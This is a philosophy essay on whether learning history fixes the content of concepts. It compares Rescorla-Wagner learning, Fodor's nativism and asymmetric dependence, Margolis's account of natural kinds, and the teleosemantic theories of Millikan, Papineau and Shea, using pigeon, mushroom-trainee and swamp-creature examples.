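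Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, stress that the rule treats the place where learning happens as one more cue. This allows a learner to follow contingencies without working out any probabilities. Take the mushroom trainee, and let λ be 100 when she gets praise and 0 when she doesn't. The room is present for every mushroom. Praise followed 18 of the 20 brown caps and 2 of the 20 pale ones, so if she learns in small steps, at the same rate from praise and from silence, her strengths settle around these values:

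V(room) + V(brown) = 90

V(room) = 10

V(brown) is therefore 80, which is λ times the ΔP of 0.8 for brown caps. The other trainee, who thought praise followed mushrooms on the left, got praise for half the mushrooms in each row. For her, V(room) is 50 and V(left) is 0. So the rule can explain why a learner goes on responding to brown caps, but not why someone would go on favouring the left row through many more mushrooms. Such a learner may have a belief and explain away the exceptions.

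Some human learning about categories fits the rule. Siegel and Allan describe an experiment by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower in which people diagnosed imaginary patients with either a common disease or a rare one. Patients with a certain symptom were equally likely to have either disease, but people who saw the symptom chose the rare one more often. Suppose that 25 of 100 patients have the rare disease, and that 10 of these and 10 of the other 75 have the symptom. The ΔP of the symptom is 10/20 − 15/80, or about 0.31, for the rare disease and −0.31 for the common one. A network that learned by the rule also favored the rare disease. But the people may have been reasoning about base rates, and someone who reasons that the noise already accounts for the shock will also show blocking. These results show that the rule can produce such learning, but leave open whether it does so in adults.

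### Whether a prediction has content

"Predicts" and "surprise" are words for states with content, so the explanation may have become circular again without our noticing. In *RW1972*, a short guide to the mathematics, Navarro calls ΣV the "expectation" of the outcome. If ΣV is literally an expectation, it is mistaken whenever the outcome does not occur. The encyclopedia entry *Kamin's Blocking Effect* likewise notes that blocking has a reputation as a case of cognitive processing in conditioning.

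The equation doesn't require this reading. Siegel and Allan also describe the cues as competing for a limited amount of strength, and sponges in a dish of water could obey the same equation without predicting anything. Suppose the dish holds 100 millilitres and a sponge soaks up 30% of the remaining water each minute. Two dry sponges put in together each take 30 millilitres in the first minute and end with 50, while a sponge added after another has soaked up all the water stays dry.

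The total associative strength, ΣV, affects what the rat does before the shock arrives, and it falls if the shock doesn't arrive. A state that prepares an animal for an event, and changes when the event fails to happen, is a reasonable candidate for a representation of that event. But even if ΣV does represent the shock, a theorist can use this expectation of shock to explain how another state came to be about the light. Her explanation would not be circular, because it doesn't assume anything about lights. She would still have to explain the expectation, perhaps by natural selection.

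The rule helps less in deciding which property a state is about, because it starts with a list of cues. Somebody has to decide that one cue is red and another is triangular before the rule can divide 100 units of strength between them. If we relabel the first cue "red or orange", and the pigeon never saw anything orange, every number stays the same. So a theorist can use the rule to answer the charge of circularity, but she needs something else to solve the disjunction problem.

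This defence works best for rats, pigeons and sea slugs, and for whatever part of human learning is equally automatic. It doesn't cover the experimental subjects who were paid for a manual response and told different things about the schedule. Under the rule, strengths change only from trial to trial, but these subjects took a contingency to hold because they understood a sentence. The same applies to someone whose skin stops responding to a tone as soon as she hears that there will be no more shocks.

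### Hypotheses made from earlier concepts

The learning-history theorist can say that people who do form an opinion about what brings reward use concepts they already have. The mushroom trainee's idea that praise follows brown caps uses her concepts of praise, brown and caps. She had all of these before she heard the word "blick", so they can help explain BLICK without circularity.

Those concepts need explaining in turn. Perhaps she acquired BROWN as a toddler by trying out ideas about what earned praise, but she needed concepts for those ideas too. She hasn't been alive forever, so the series must end in states that she didn't acquire by forming hypotheses. Some may be indicators recruited by simple conditioning. Others may be innate and owe their content to evolution. Fodor's followers are comfortable with a rich stock of innate concepts. In *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work*, Rey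 describes Fodor's "language of thought", an inner system of symbols in which thinking takes place, as innate and very likely present in some form even in ants.

Evolution can end the regress only if selection can make a state represent one thing rather than another. Sober's reply to Fodor gives some reason to think it can, but doesn't guarantee that every innate concept has a definite content.

Even if it does, learning history explains less than its defenders hoped. Suppose BLICK is the complex concept BROWN-CAPPED MUSHROOM. Then what it applies to follows from what its parts apply to and how they combine. Someone who combined the same parts in a daydream would have a concept with the same content, even if no one had ever praised her for using it. The trainee's history explains only why she formed this concept and attached the word "blick" to it.

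A small innate stock can yield many concepts. Three features that a thing may have or lack distinguish eight kinds of thing, and a concept could cover any of the 2⁸, or 256, possible sets of those kinds. With ten features, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets. But nobody could learn a concept that the available parts cannot express. *Learning Matters* (Margolis and Laurence, 2011) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's comparison with a typewriter, which can produce any number of English sentences but no Hebrew letters.

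This limit could be severe. We can build BACHELOR from UNMARRIED and MAN, but few other words have such exact definitions, and nobody has found one for "dog" in terms of colours, shapes and sounds. If no such definition exists, a child cannot build DOG out of sensory concepts, so either DOG is innate or she acquires it in some other way.

### Fodor's argument against learning concepts

Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that testing hypotheses cannot give anyone a new simple concept. *Fodor on Concepts* explains the argument with a game in which a learner sorts cards by whether they are "miv". She gets a cookie when she correctly identifies a miv card, and a bolt of lightning strikes her when she fails. "Miv" means red and round.

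1. The learner finds out what "miv" means by testing guesses, such as "a card is miv if and only if it is red and round".
2. To test this guess, she has to think of cards as red and round.
3. She can do this only if she already has the concept RED AND ROUND.
4. So the cookies teach her which of her concepts goes with the word, but they don't give her the concept.

In 1975 Fodor accepted that a learner could build the concept RED AND ROUND from RED and ROUND, and thought that only concepts without parts had to be innate. But he also argued that most single words express concepts without parts. In later work he concluded that nearly all of these concepts, including CARBURETTOR, are innate, a conclusion hardly anyone else accepted.

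In *LOT 2* (2008), Fodor withdrew his exception for complex concepts. A learner who tests whether a word means green or triangular must already be thinking of things as green or triangular, so she can't acquire that concept through the test either. Fodor saw no other way to learn a concept, so he concluded that nobody learns one. He no longer inferred that concepts are innate, because someone might acquire a concept without learning it, for example from a blow on the head. He came to think that ordinary experience also leads to concepts through brain processes that are not learning.

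One passage in *LOT 2*, which Margolis and Laurence quote, comes very close to the argument from apparent contingencies. Two learners can acquire different concepts that apply to the same things. Fodor asks what could explain this other than that one learner came to think "All those things are Cs" while the other thought "all those things are C*s". He takes this to show that learning a concept must consist in testing hypotheses.

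That inference is unjustified, since two pigeons can learn different things from the same red triangles without forming any hypotheses. Margolis and Laurence give another answer for concepts that apply to exactly the same things everywhere, not just in training. Two such concepts can differ as mental symbols or in the inferences a thinker draws with them, and a process other than hypothesis testing could produce either concept.

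The answer also depends on what it means to have a concept already. A reader commenting on *Fodor on Concepts* points out that the claim that CARBURETTOR is innate isn't very controversial if it means only that a human brain can represent carburettors and a cat's brain can't. The claim would also be compatible with learning the concept, since being able to form a thought is different from having formed it.

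### Learning a dance

Margolis and Laurence reject both of Fodor's claims, that testing hypotheses cannot produce a concept and that there is no other way to learn one. Against the first, they describe a dancer who has missed a class on Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance with eight moves. She watches the others, forms an idea of the sequence, and corrects it as she notices mistakes. Eventually only one move is missing, and on her last viewing she realises that it is "casting up", just before the final turn. She is now sure of the whole sequence, although she has not yet run through it in her mind. When she does, she forms a complex concept of the dance for the first time, having already gathered the evidence for it.

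A less confident dancer might think of the whole sequence and then watch again to check it. Fodor would say that she had the concept before she finished learning it. Margolis and Laurence answer that learning takes time and can include both acquiring the concept and then confirming it. This seems right, since Fodor's argument relies on treating learning as finished once the concept appears.

They also describe ways of learning that don't involve testing a hypothesis. A person who has only ever seen white swans acquires BLACK SWAN by seeing a black one. A student acquires VALID ARGUMENT by understanding her teacher's definition. A mechanism might also keep count of pairs of features and form a new concept whenever many things have both and few have only one. This mechanism would give the pigeon trained on red triangles the concept RED AND TRIANGULAR, since the pigeon never saw one feature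 without the other.

The dancer and the swan-watcher both have what they need to assemble a new concept. Margolis and Laurence's reply succeeds in showing that learners like them learn something, but it doesn't show that their history gives the new concept its content, since that content still comes from the concept's parts.

### Acquiring a concept of bees

Margolis's account is more ambitious, because it concerns concepts without parts. A child sees some bees and notices their shape, their movements and perhaps their colour. She stores this information with a new mental symbol. She is also disposed to think that a living thing belongs to its kind because of something hidden inside it that causes its appearance, a disposition psychologists call essentialism. Margolis judges from the evidence that children have it by age three or four and possibly by two, though he notes that some psychologists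 dispute this.

From then on, bees trigger the symbol. A good toy bee triggers it too, but the child would withdraw her judgment if she learned that the toy lacked whatever makes bees look as they do. Margolis combines this with Fodor's theory that, roughly, a symbol is about the cause that its other causes depend on. On that theory, the symbol is now a concept of bees. The child never needed a hypothesis about what makes something a bee, and she may never find out.

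Margolis's account handles one kind of case better than Dretske's. If a child has never met a fox and would call one "dog" even at close range, Dretske's account seems to imply that her concept covers foxes. On Margolis's account, calling the fox a dog is a mistake if she would take the word back on learning that the animal has a different inner nature from the dogs she knows.

This leaves open how different that nature must be. A dachshund is also a dog and an animal. Margolis points to evidence that people find it especially natural to classify things at the most general level where members of a kind still have similar shapes. This favours DOG over ANIMAL and DACHSHUND. It less clearly favours DOG over a concept that covers both dogs and foxes, since their shapes are much alike, so the child's willingness to take the word back has to rule that concept out. But people don't always take a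 word back. Those who learn that two different minerals look like jade tend to go on calling both of them jade.

Fodor objected that a learner may learn a theory about a thing without learning the concept of it. Some ancient Greeks thought that stars were holes in the heavens, and they could still think about stars. He added that a person might acquire a theory, and with it a concept, by being dropped on her head. Margolis and Laurence reply that freak cases are irrelevant, because Fodor had claimed that nobody can learn a concept and so needs to show that the child watching bees doesn't learn one either. They are right, and the Greek example helps a defender of learning, since it suggests that people can be badly wrong about what they have learned to think about.

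The child's essentialism has content, because it involves some grasp of kinds, causes and insides. None of this content is about bees, so the account is not circular, but it relies on an endowment that her encounters with bees don't explain. Those encounters explain why she acquired BEE and not BROCCOLI, and praise plays no part in this. Margolis adds that a child can acquire a concept of a kind she has never seen by relying on adults who can recognise it. This again requires a disposition to trust them rather than a reward.

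His account is about natural kinds, and he leaves open whether other types of concept have their own special mechanisms. Essentialism doesn't help with a pigeon that would keep pecking at a red circle whatever we showed it about the circle's insides. It also doesn't help with the forager if her concept is supposed to be about edible mushrooms, which have no hidden nature in common.

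## Later learning-based accounts and Fodor's alternative without history

All edible mushrooms feed the forager without making her ill, though they share no hidden nature. Some philosophers explain content by shared effects of this kind. On their view, an animal's state is about whatever must be true for the behaviour it prompts to succeed. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau developed this idea in the 1980s, and Nicholas Shea later revised it. All three hold that past success helps to fix content. Fodor thought such theories could not assign definite contents, and he proposed a theory in which the past plays no part.

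### Content as a condition for success

Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates the idea with vervet monkeys in Kenya, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The monkeys run into the trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. The monkey that gives the call is the producer, and the monkey that acts on it is the consumer. Looking up helps the consumer survive if an eagle is about, so that call means that an eagle is about. The producer and the consumer can also be parts of one animal, such as its systems for sight and for movement.

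In general, suppose that a state R prompts the consumer to do B, and that the consumer has the function of achieving an end E. Papineau's rule is then:

R represents C, where C is the condition that ensures that B brings about E

Papineau's rule for what a state R represents does not depend on what causes R. Suppose that clouds and aeroplanes set off 95 of every 100 eagle calls, and eagles only five. Selection could still favour monkeys that give this many false alarms, because a wasted glance does little harm and a missed eagle can be fatal. The call still means eagle, because glancing up achieves something only when there is an eagle. Papineau thinks he avoids the disjunction problem because he never has to separate the right causes of a state from the wrong ones.

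Papineau does have to choose the right end, because a frog's snap at a fly has several results. The fly goes into the frog's stomach, the nutrients go into its blood, and eventually the frog may leave more offspring. So the state that prompts the snap might represent a fly, a stomach-filler or a source of nutrients. Papineau answers that each part of an animal has a specific function. The heart's function is to pump blood, and it has performed that function even if the blood carries no oxygen because the lungs have failed. Likewise, the system that controls the frog's head and tongue has performed its function once it has caught the insect, so its signal represents a flying insect. Papineau had earlier thought that the frog's state had no definite content, but he changed his mind because of the notion of specific functions, which he took from the philosopher Karen Neander.

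In an animal with desires, E is whatever the desire is for. A state that guides a thirsty monkey to a stream represents water in the stream, even if drinking won't do the monkey any good. If the stream has dried up but the monkey finds a pool on the way, it gets its drink although its belief was false. Papineau says this was luck, and the word "ensures" in his rule supports this. Water in the stream would have ensured that walking there worked, whereas the pool just happened to be on the way.

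All this assumes that the states have functions. Natural selection may have given alarm calls their functions, but it can't have given one to the concept of a toothpick, so a theory of learned concepts needs another source of functions.

### Functions derived from a learning mechanism

Millikan defines a "proper function" by history. Roughly, a proper function of an organ or instinct is something its ancestors did that helps explain why it exists now. Her full definition also covers learned behaviour, customs and words.

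A state a child has just formed has no ancestors in the ordinary sense, so Millikan introduced derived functions. *Millikan’s teleosemantic machinery* uses the chameleon as an example. The mechanism that changes a chameleon's skin colour has the direct function of hiding the animal from predators against its background. When the chameleon crouches on a brown branch, its brown skin has the derived function of matching that branch. Papineau notes that the skin has this function even if the mechanism has never produced that shade of brown before.

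Learned states could get functions in the same way. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, discusses how infants learn to recognise people. Infants prefer to look at faces, which lets them learn the patterns that distinguish one person from another. Suppose this mechanism evolved for keeping track of individuals, and an infant uses it to learn her aunt's face. The state she forms then has the function of tracking her aunt, even if nobody has rewarded her for recognising anyone. The function is specific because the mechanism's job and the person in front of her together determine which individual the state is supposed to track.

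Conditioning is less helpful. Shea describes its evolved job as tracking something useful that correlates with patterns in the animal's input. But many things correlate with a noise, and that job doesn't settle which of them a rat's new state is supposed to track. Shea concludes that the function of such a state is highly indeterminate until it begins to guide behaviour.

Some critics object that Millikan's approach cannot explain evolutionarily new concepts such as DEMOCRACY. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, replies that this objection rests on a misunderstanding of her theory. Kingsbury, in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, also thinks that the details of the theory deal with new mental states. They seem right that novelty alone is no obstacle, since the chameleon's shade may also be new.

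It is harder to specify a function for the learning mechanism that would yield the concept DOG. Forming a concept of the kind the child's samples belong to would not be enough, because her samples are pets and mammals as well as dogs. The mechanism's function would have to include favouring one level of classification, as Margolis thinks people do. The more specific the function, the more the concept's content comes from the child's innate endowment rather than her lessons.

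### Learning as a kind of selection

Papineau accepts derived functions but thinks learning can also provide functions directly. He treats learning as selection within a single lifetime. If learning favoured a response because of some effect, the response has the function of producing that effect. He suggests the concepts TABLE and TOOTHPICK may have acquired their functions this way. He also mentions ways of thinking that children pick up from their parents without inheriting genes for them. These may spread because they help the families that have them.

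Papineau's rule resembles Dretske's recruitment but assigns different contents. On Dretske's 1988 account, the state that makes a rat press a lever is about the light, because it indicated the light when the food reward gave it control of the pressing. On Papineau's rule, the state is about whatever condition ensures that pressing brings food. The light and that condition occur together as long as the box works. If the light comes on while the feeder is empty, the state is correct on Dretske's account but, at least if it has no other use, mistaken on Papineau's.

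Not everyone agrees that learning is selection. *Learning and selection* considers two ways of developing Papineau's suggestion and argues that both fail to give beliefs functions. One obvious difference is that selection among rabbits works through their offspring, whereas a sea slug can learn by strengthening an existing neural connection, which has no offspring. *Teleosemantics, selection and novel contents* (2019), by Papineau and the philosopher Justin Garson, develops the suggestion that operant conditioning and the neural selection underlying it should also count as selection.

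A thing might be said to have a function whenever it exists now because of what it did in the past, whether or not it has offspring. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed a definition along these lines in 1973, but two of Shea's examples show that it is too broad. A small rock on a river bed stays where it is because it holds a larger rock in place. A leaking gas hose keeps leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes close enough to fix it. Both persist because of their effects, but the hose surely doesn't have the function of poisoning people. So anyone who bases functions on learning has to explain what learning has that the hose lacks.

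### Outcomes that feedback has stabilised

Shea counts an outcome as stabilised if producing it has contributed to a lineage's evolutionary success, to the survival of the individual organism, or to learning through feedback. For example, a child claps, her parent smiles, and she learns to clap more often. Shea says her clapping now has the function of making the parent smile, regardless of any role evolution played.

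He also requires that the outcome be robust. The animal must produce it in response to a range of different inputs and achieve it in a range of relevant circumstances. Someone who can touch a target on a screen from many starting positions meets this condition. Shea calls an outcome that is both robust and stabilised a task function. (He allows that a designer can give a machine task functions too, but sets those aside because they depend on the designer's thoughts.)

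Task functions supply a standard of success, and Shea looks for content in the internal states that explain how the success came about. He uses an imaginary machine that moves along a line and has to recharge its battery at one point on it. The machine contains a quantity r that varies with its position and a quantity t that at first changes at random. When the machine happens to recharge, t stays at its current value. The machine's speed then depends on the difference between them:

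δ = t − r

Suppose the charger is at position 10 and the machine is at position 3. Then δ is 7, and the machine moves forward until δ is 0. If a fault makes r too high by 2, δ reaches 0 at position 8 and the machine stops short of the charger. Shea can explain the successful trip by saying that r represented the machine's position correctly, and the failure by saying that r misrepresented it.

But r correlates with other things as well, such as activity in the machine's sensors. To choose between them, Shea first defines the relevant kind of correlation. A state carries information about a condition G if:

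P(G | the state) ≠ P(G)

The correlation must also hold for a single reason everywhere the animal uses it. Suppose a certain shade of green on meat comes from a harmful bacterium, and someone who has learned this avoids leaves of the same shade. If those leaves happen to be poisonous, she is right to avoid them, but only by accident, because nothing connects the two correlations.

On Shea's account, a state represents the condition whose correlation with it explains success without relying on a further correlation. The frog's state correlates with small black things, but this helps explain how frogs fed themselves only if we add that small black things were usually nutritious. Its correlation with nutritious flying objects needs no such addition, so nutritious flying objects are the better candidate for its content. Unlike Papineau, Shea doesn't need to identify a consumer, but he does require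 the state to correlate with what it represents.

This still leaves some contents undetermined. The machine's t correlates equally well with the location of the charger and with the location of somewhere worth reaching. Shea accepts that nothing determines which of these t represents, because the machine is too simple for the difference to matter.

The philosopher Robert Rupert listed many outputs that are not successes. Shea replies that task functions pick out the outputs that are successes, at least in many central cases in cognitive science. He limits his theory to the unconscious processes that guide activities such as reaching, and sets beliefs and desires aside.

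### Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence

Fodor published his alternative in 1987 and revised it several times. Foxes sometimes trigger the child's symbol DOG, but only because she mistakes them for dogs. If dogs didn't trigger the symbol, foxes wouldn't either, but dogs would still trigger it if foxes stopped doing so, perhaps because she got better at telling them apart. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories, DOG means dog if three conditions hold.

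1. It is a law that dogs cause DOG.
2. If things other than dogs cause DOG, their doing so depends on dogs doing so, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at a single time.

A "law" here is a generalisation that allows exceptions, like the laws of geology. The theory also rules out "dog or fox" as the content of DOG. If dogs stopped causing DOG, it would no longer be a law that dogs or foxes cause it, but if that law failed, dogs alone could still cause DOG.

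Fodor needs the condition about time because one connection can be learned through another. Under this condition, meaning depends only on which connections would break now if others broke now. Pavlov's dogs salivated at food and later at a bell, and the bell had this effect only because food did. If the order in which connections formed were enough to fix meaning, salivation would mean food. Someone might also come to apply a symbol to dogs through seeing foxes, and Fodor did not want the symbol to mean fox for that reason.

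Learning history therefore plays no part in Fodor's theory. Philosophers often test this kind of difference with Swampman, an exact copy of a human being that lightning produces by chance in a swamp. A copy of the trained child would have no past, but foxes would still trigger her symbol only because dogs do, just as in the original. On Fodor's theory, her symbol would therefore mean dog at once. Papineau replies that he is describing what representation is in the actual world, as chemists describe water, and that imaginary creatures are irrelevant. He admits that his theory would be false if Swampman existed.

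Shea imagines two swamp monkeys, one of which reaches for grapes while the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. He says that neither is making a mistake when they first appear. One soon gets grapes and learns from getting them, and from then on there is a difference between success and failure. This position is more attractive than denying forever that such creatures can think, but it is still odd that a perfect copy of a child should have to wait for feedback before she can think about dogs.

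The most serious objection to Fodor is about why the dependence holds. The question in the encyclopedia entry is why foxes should be able to cause a pattern of activity in somebody's brain only because dogs can. The natural answer, that the pattern means dog and she mistakes the fox for a dog, is circular, because the dependence was supposed to explain what the pattern means. Other causes don't seem to depend on dogs at all. An electrode in the right place could trigger DOG in someone whom dogs had never affected, and then the second condition fails.

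Fodor discussed a problem about the stages between the dog and the symbol DOG. Suppose that dogs cause DOG only by way of one kind of retinal image. If such images stopped causing DOG, so would dogs. But if dogs came to look different, they would stop causing DOG, while the images still could. The image then satisfies Fodor's conditions better than the dog does. In practice, dogs produce many images and sounds, and any one of these could stop causing DOG while the others continued, so there may be no single connection on which all the others depend.

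Things that people can't tell apart raise a further difficulty. Jadeite and nephrite look alike, and before chemists could distinguish them, anything that stopped one from triggering the symbol JADE would have stopped the other. Each one's link to the symbol depends on the other's, so JADE cannot mean either of them. By the same reasoning, a child who couldn't tell foxes from dogs even at close range would not have a concept of dogs alone. Fodor had used a very similar example against Dretske.

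*A Theory of Reference*, a critical discussion of Fodor's proposal, doubts whether we can judge the counterfactuals without knowing what the words mean. People who pretend to be soldiers cause others to say "soldier". If they didn't, perhaps it would be because everyone saw through every impostor, but more probably it would be because the word meant something else, and then real soldiers wouldn't cause people to say it either. The paper also invents the word "superbillionaire" for anyone with at least a hundred billion dollars. If the half-dozen superbillionaires hide their wealth and never use the word, they may never cause anybody to say it, but it still refers to them. Fodor could reply that they would cause people to say it if people knew the relevant facts, but one has to know what "superbillionaire" means to know which facts are relevant.

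### Three learners

The four theories have different implications for three cases. Two pigeons had the same training with red triangles, but one came to rely on colour and the other on shape. (The real birds may have learned something about both.) Another pigeon got food from a timer whatever it did, and began hopping. The mushroom trainee got praise for edible mushrooms but sorted them by their brown caps. Shea's remark about accidental rewards, described below, applies directly to the hopping pigeon. The other entries in the table are inferences from the theories, not claims that these philosophers make about these learners.

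| | The two pigeons | The pigeon on the timer | The mushroom trainee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | A peck will bring food (both birds) | Probably nothing | Probably edible |
| Papineau | A peck will bring food (both birds) | Nothing | Edible, or will earn praise |
| Shea | A peck will bring food, or is worth making (both birds) | Nothing | Edible, or will earn praise |
| Fodor | Red (one bird), triangular (the other) | Whatever the hopping state's causes depend on, if anything | Brown-capped |

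Papineau focuses on the state that now makes each pigeon peck and the condition under which pecking would bring food. Neither redness nor triangularity ensures that pecking does so, as both birds could have found out when the food stopped. So on his view the two states have the same content, and the birds differ only in how they detect that condition.

Papineau argues the same way about the kimu, an imaginary species that the philosopher Paul Pietroski invented as an objection. The kimu's only enemies are the snorf, which hunt at dawn and climb badly. A mutation gives some kimu a new state that makes them approach red things, so they climb hills to see the sunrise and escape. Pietroski thinks that this state obviously represents red. Papineau answers that if the state does nothing except keep kimu away from snorf, it is reasonable to say that it represents safety from snorf. If their colour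 vision also helped them to find apples and avoid blood, the state could represent red. Pigeons use colour for many purposes, so on this view a pigeon may well have a state that represents red, but it had that state before training and acquired a state about food during training.

Fodor's theory distinguishes the two birds. In the bird that relies on colour, red triangles trigger the pecking state only because red things do, and a red circle would trigger it too. In the other bird, red triangles trigger the state only because triangles do. This fits the intuition that the birds learned different things, without appealing to either bird's beliefs about the food.

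The timer case is a problem for any theory that depends on a successful outcome, because hopping never produced the food. Shea says that when a response happens to bring a reward and nothing systematic explains why, it "does not even start to generate stabilized functions". The hopping didn't bring a reward even by chance. On Papineau's rule, there is no condition in which hopping would have ensured food. On Millikan's theory, the pigeon's learning mechanism may have the job of fitting its behaviour to whatever brings food, but here no behaviour brought food, so the mechanism had nothing to match, like a chameleon's skin on clear glass.

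These verdicts apply only to the hopping. If Staddon and Simmelhag are right that pigeons in such experiments track the time since their last feeding, the bird may also have a state that tracks when food is due. That state could have content on Shea's account if it helped the bird get to the feeder in time. Fodor's account doesn't require success of any kind. If being in the cage triggers the hopping state, and other causes trigger it only because being in the cage does, he could say that the state is about the cage, or deny that it is the kind of state that has content, as he would for salivation.

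The trainee is the most revealing of the three, because on Shea's principles she comes out with a concept she would not recognise. The state that prompts her to say "blick" occurs when she sees a brown cap, and it carries information about edibility:

P(edible | brown cap) = 18/20 = 0.9

P(edible) = 20/40 = 0.5

The state correlates perfectly with brown caps, but this explains why she was praised only if we add that brown caps usually went with edible mushrooms. Its correlation with edibility explains the praise more directly. So the state represents edible mushrooms, or perhaps mushrooms that will earn praise, and she made four mistakes. This assumes that brown caps and edibility go together for some reason, such as which species grow in that wood. If they coincided only in the teacher's basket, Shea could not use the correlation.

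On Fodor's account, edible mushrooms trigger BLICK only because many of them are brown. If brown caps stopped triggering it, edible mushrooms would stop too. But if every brown mushroom became poisonous overnight, brown caps would still trigger it. The concept is therefore about brown caps, so she made no mistakes. If she defers to the teacher, the dependence is less clear, because brown caps might trigger BLICK only as long as she thinks he would agree.

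The learner who decided that praise followed the mushrooms on the left had a state that carried no information about edibility, so Shea's account gives it no content. On Papineau's view, learning did not select the state either, because praise never depended on a mushroom's position. Fodor can say that her word means "on the left", as most people would.

### What the verdicts cost

Papineau and Shea avoid the circularity by describing rewards, correlations and persistence without mentioning what the learner thinks brings reward. They avoid the other half of the dilemma by denying that learners who rely on different cues must acquire concepts of different things. A trainee who relies on brown caps and one who relies on smell can both have a concept of edible mushrooms, since both succeeded because the mushrooms were edible.

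Papineau offers a reason to accept this, apart from saving the theory, which is that truth should explain success. If he believes there are lobsters in a bay, he puts his traps there, and if the belief is true he catches lobsters. Suppose the forager eats 20 brown mushrooms, thrives on 18 and is ill after two. If her state represents edibility, it was true 18 times and false twice, which matches how she fared. If it represents brown caps, it was true all 20 times, so its truth doesn't explain why she was ill after two of them.

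That argument is good for a creature with just one relevant state, but weaker for the forager, who could have two beliefs, that this mushroom is brown and that brown mushrooms are good to eat. The first is always true and the second has exceptions, and together they explain her meals equally well. When success depends on several beliefs at once, it cannot fix the content of each one. Shea's decision to leave beliefs aside therefore seems wise, but it means that his account doesn't obviously apply to the concepts that started the dispute.

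A learning-based account must also choose between being edible and earning praise as the content of what is learned. Papineau's specific functions can settle which effect counts in a chain such as catching, swallowing and digesting, but they don't obviously help here, because edibility and the teacher's readiness to praise both come before the reward. For the child learning "dog", the choice is between a dog being present and her parents being about to approve. If the condition is approval, she succeeds even when she says "dog" of a fox that fools her parents at dusk.

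Papineau's treatment of the kimu suggests a solution. The child goes on to use DOG when she wants to throw a stick for something that will bring it back, or to avoid a bite. Her parents' approval doesn't ensure that she achieves these ends, whereas the presence of a dog helps. The trainee might likewise use BLICK to choose mushrooms for soup, where edibility matters, or for a painting, where colour does. This seems to me the most promising version of the account, but it makes the content depend on what the learner does with the concept after her lessons, and much less on the praise that taught her the word.

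Other philosophers doubt that success can ever yield content as definite as our thoughts seem to have. In the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Gualtiero defended this family of theories against colleagues who had given up on it, and some of them answered in the comments. Frances Egan wrote that whatever relation a mental state has to cows, it also has to undetached parts of cows. Dan Ryder replied that the most natural way to explain why a system for tracking objects evolved is to cite whole objects, not their parts. His reply is much like Sober's point that selection for a trait depends on what causes what.

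Kenneth Aizawa's example in the same discussion is harder to answer. Primates may have evolved colour vision because it helped them to find fruit. One could equally say that their visual states represent fruit, or that they represent red, roundish things, which were beneficial to eat because they were usually fruit. Both accounts mention only natural causes. Shea has a definite rule, which is to prefer correlations that need no further correlation, and it selects fruit. Whether the rule is right or merely convenient depends on whether one already thinks that contents should explain success.

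Millikan's account depends on innate resources. It can give a newly learned state a definite function without appealing to the learner's beliefs about reward, but only if the mechanism that produced the state has a sufficiently definite job. Evolution may well have provided such mechanisms for faces. It is much less plausible that we have one whose job, combined with exposure to 40 mushrooms, yields the concept of an edible mushroom and no other.

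Fodor avoids the dilemma by giving up the learning-history account. He can agree that learners with the same training acquire different concepts without having to explain this by what they took the contingency to be. But he needs to explain, without relying on what the symbol means, why one connection depends on another. The child's training is an obvious candidate. She acquired the symbol from encounters with dogs, and foxes trigger it now because they look like the animals she learned from. Fodor could accept that this history causes the dependence and still deny that it is part of what her concept's content consists in.
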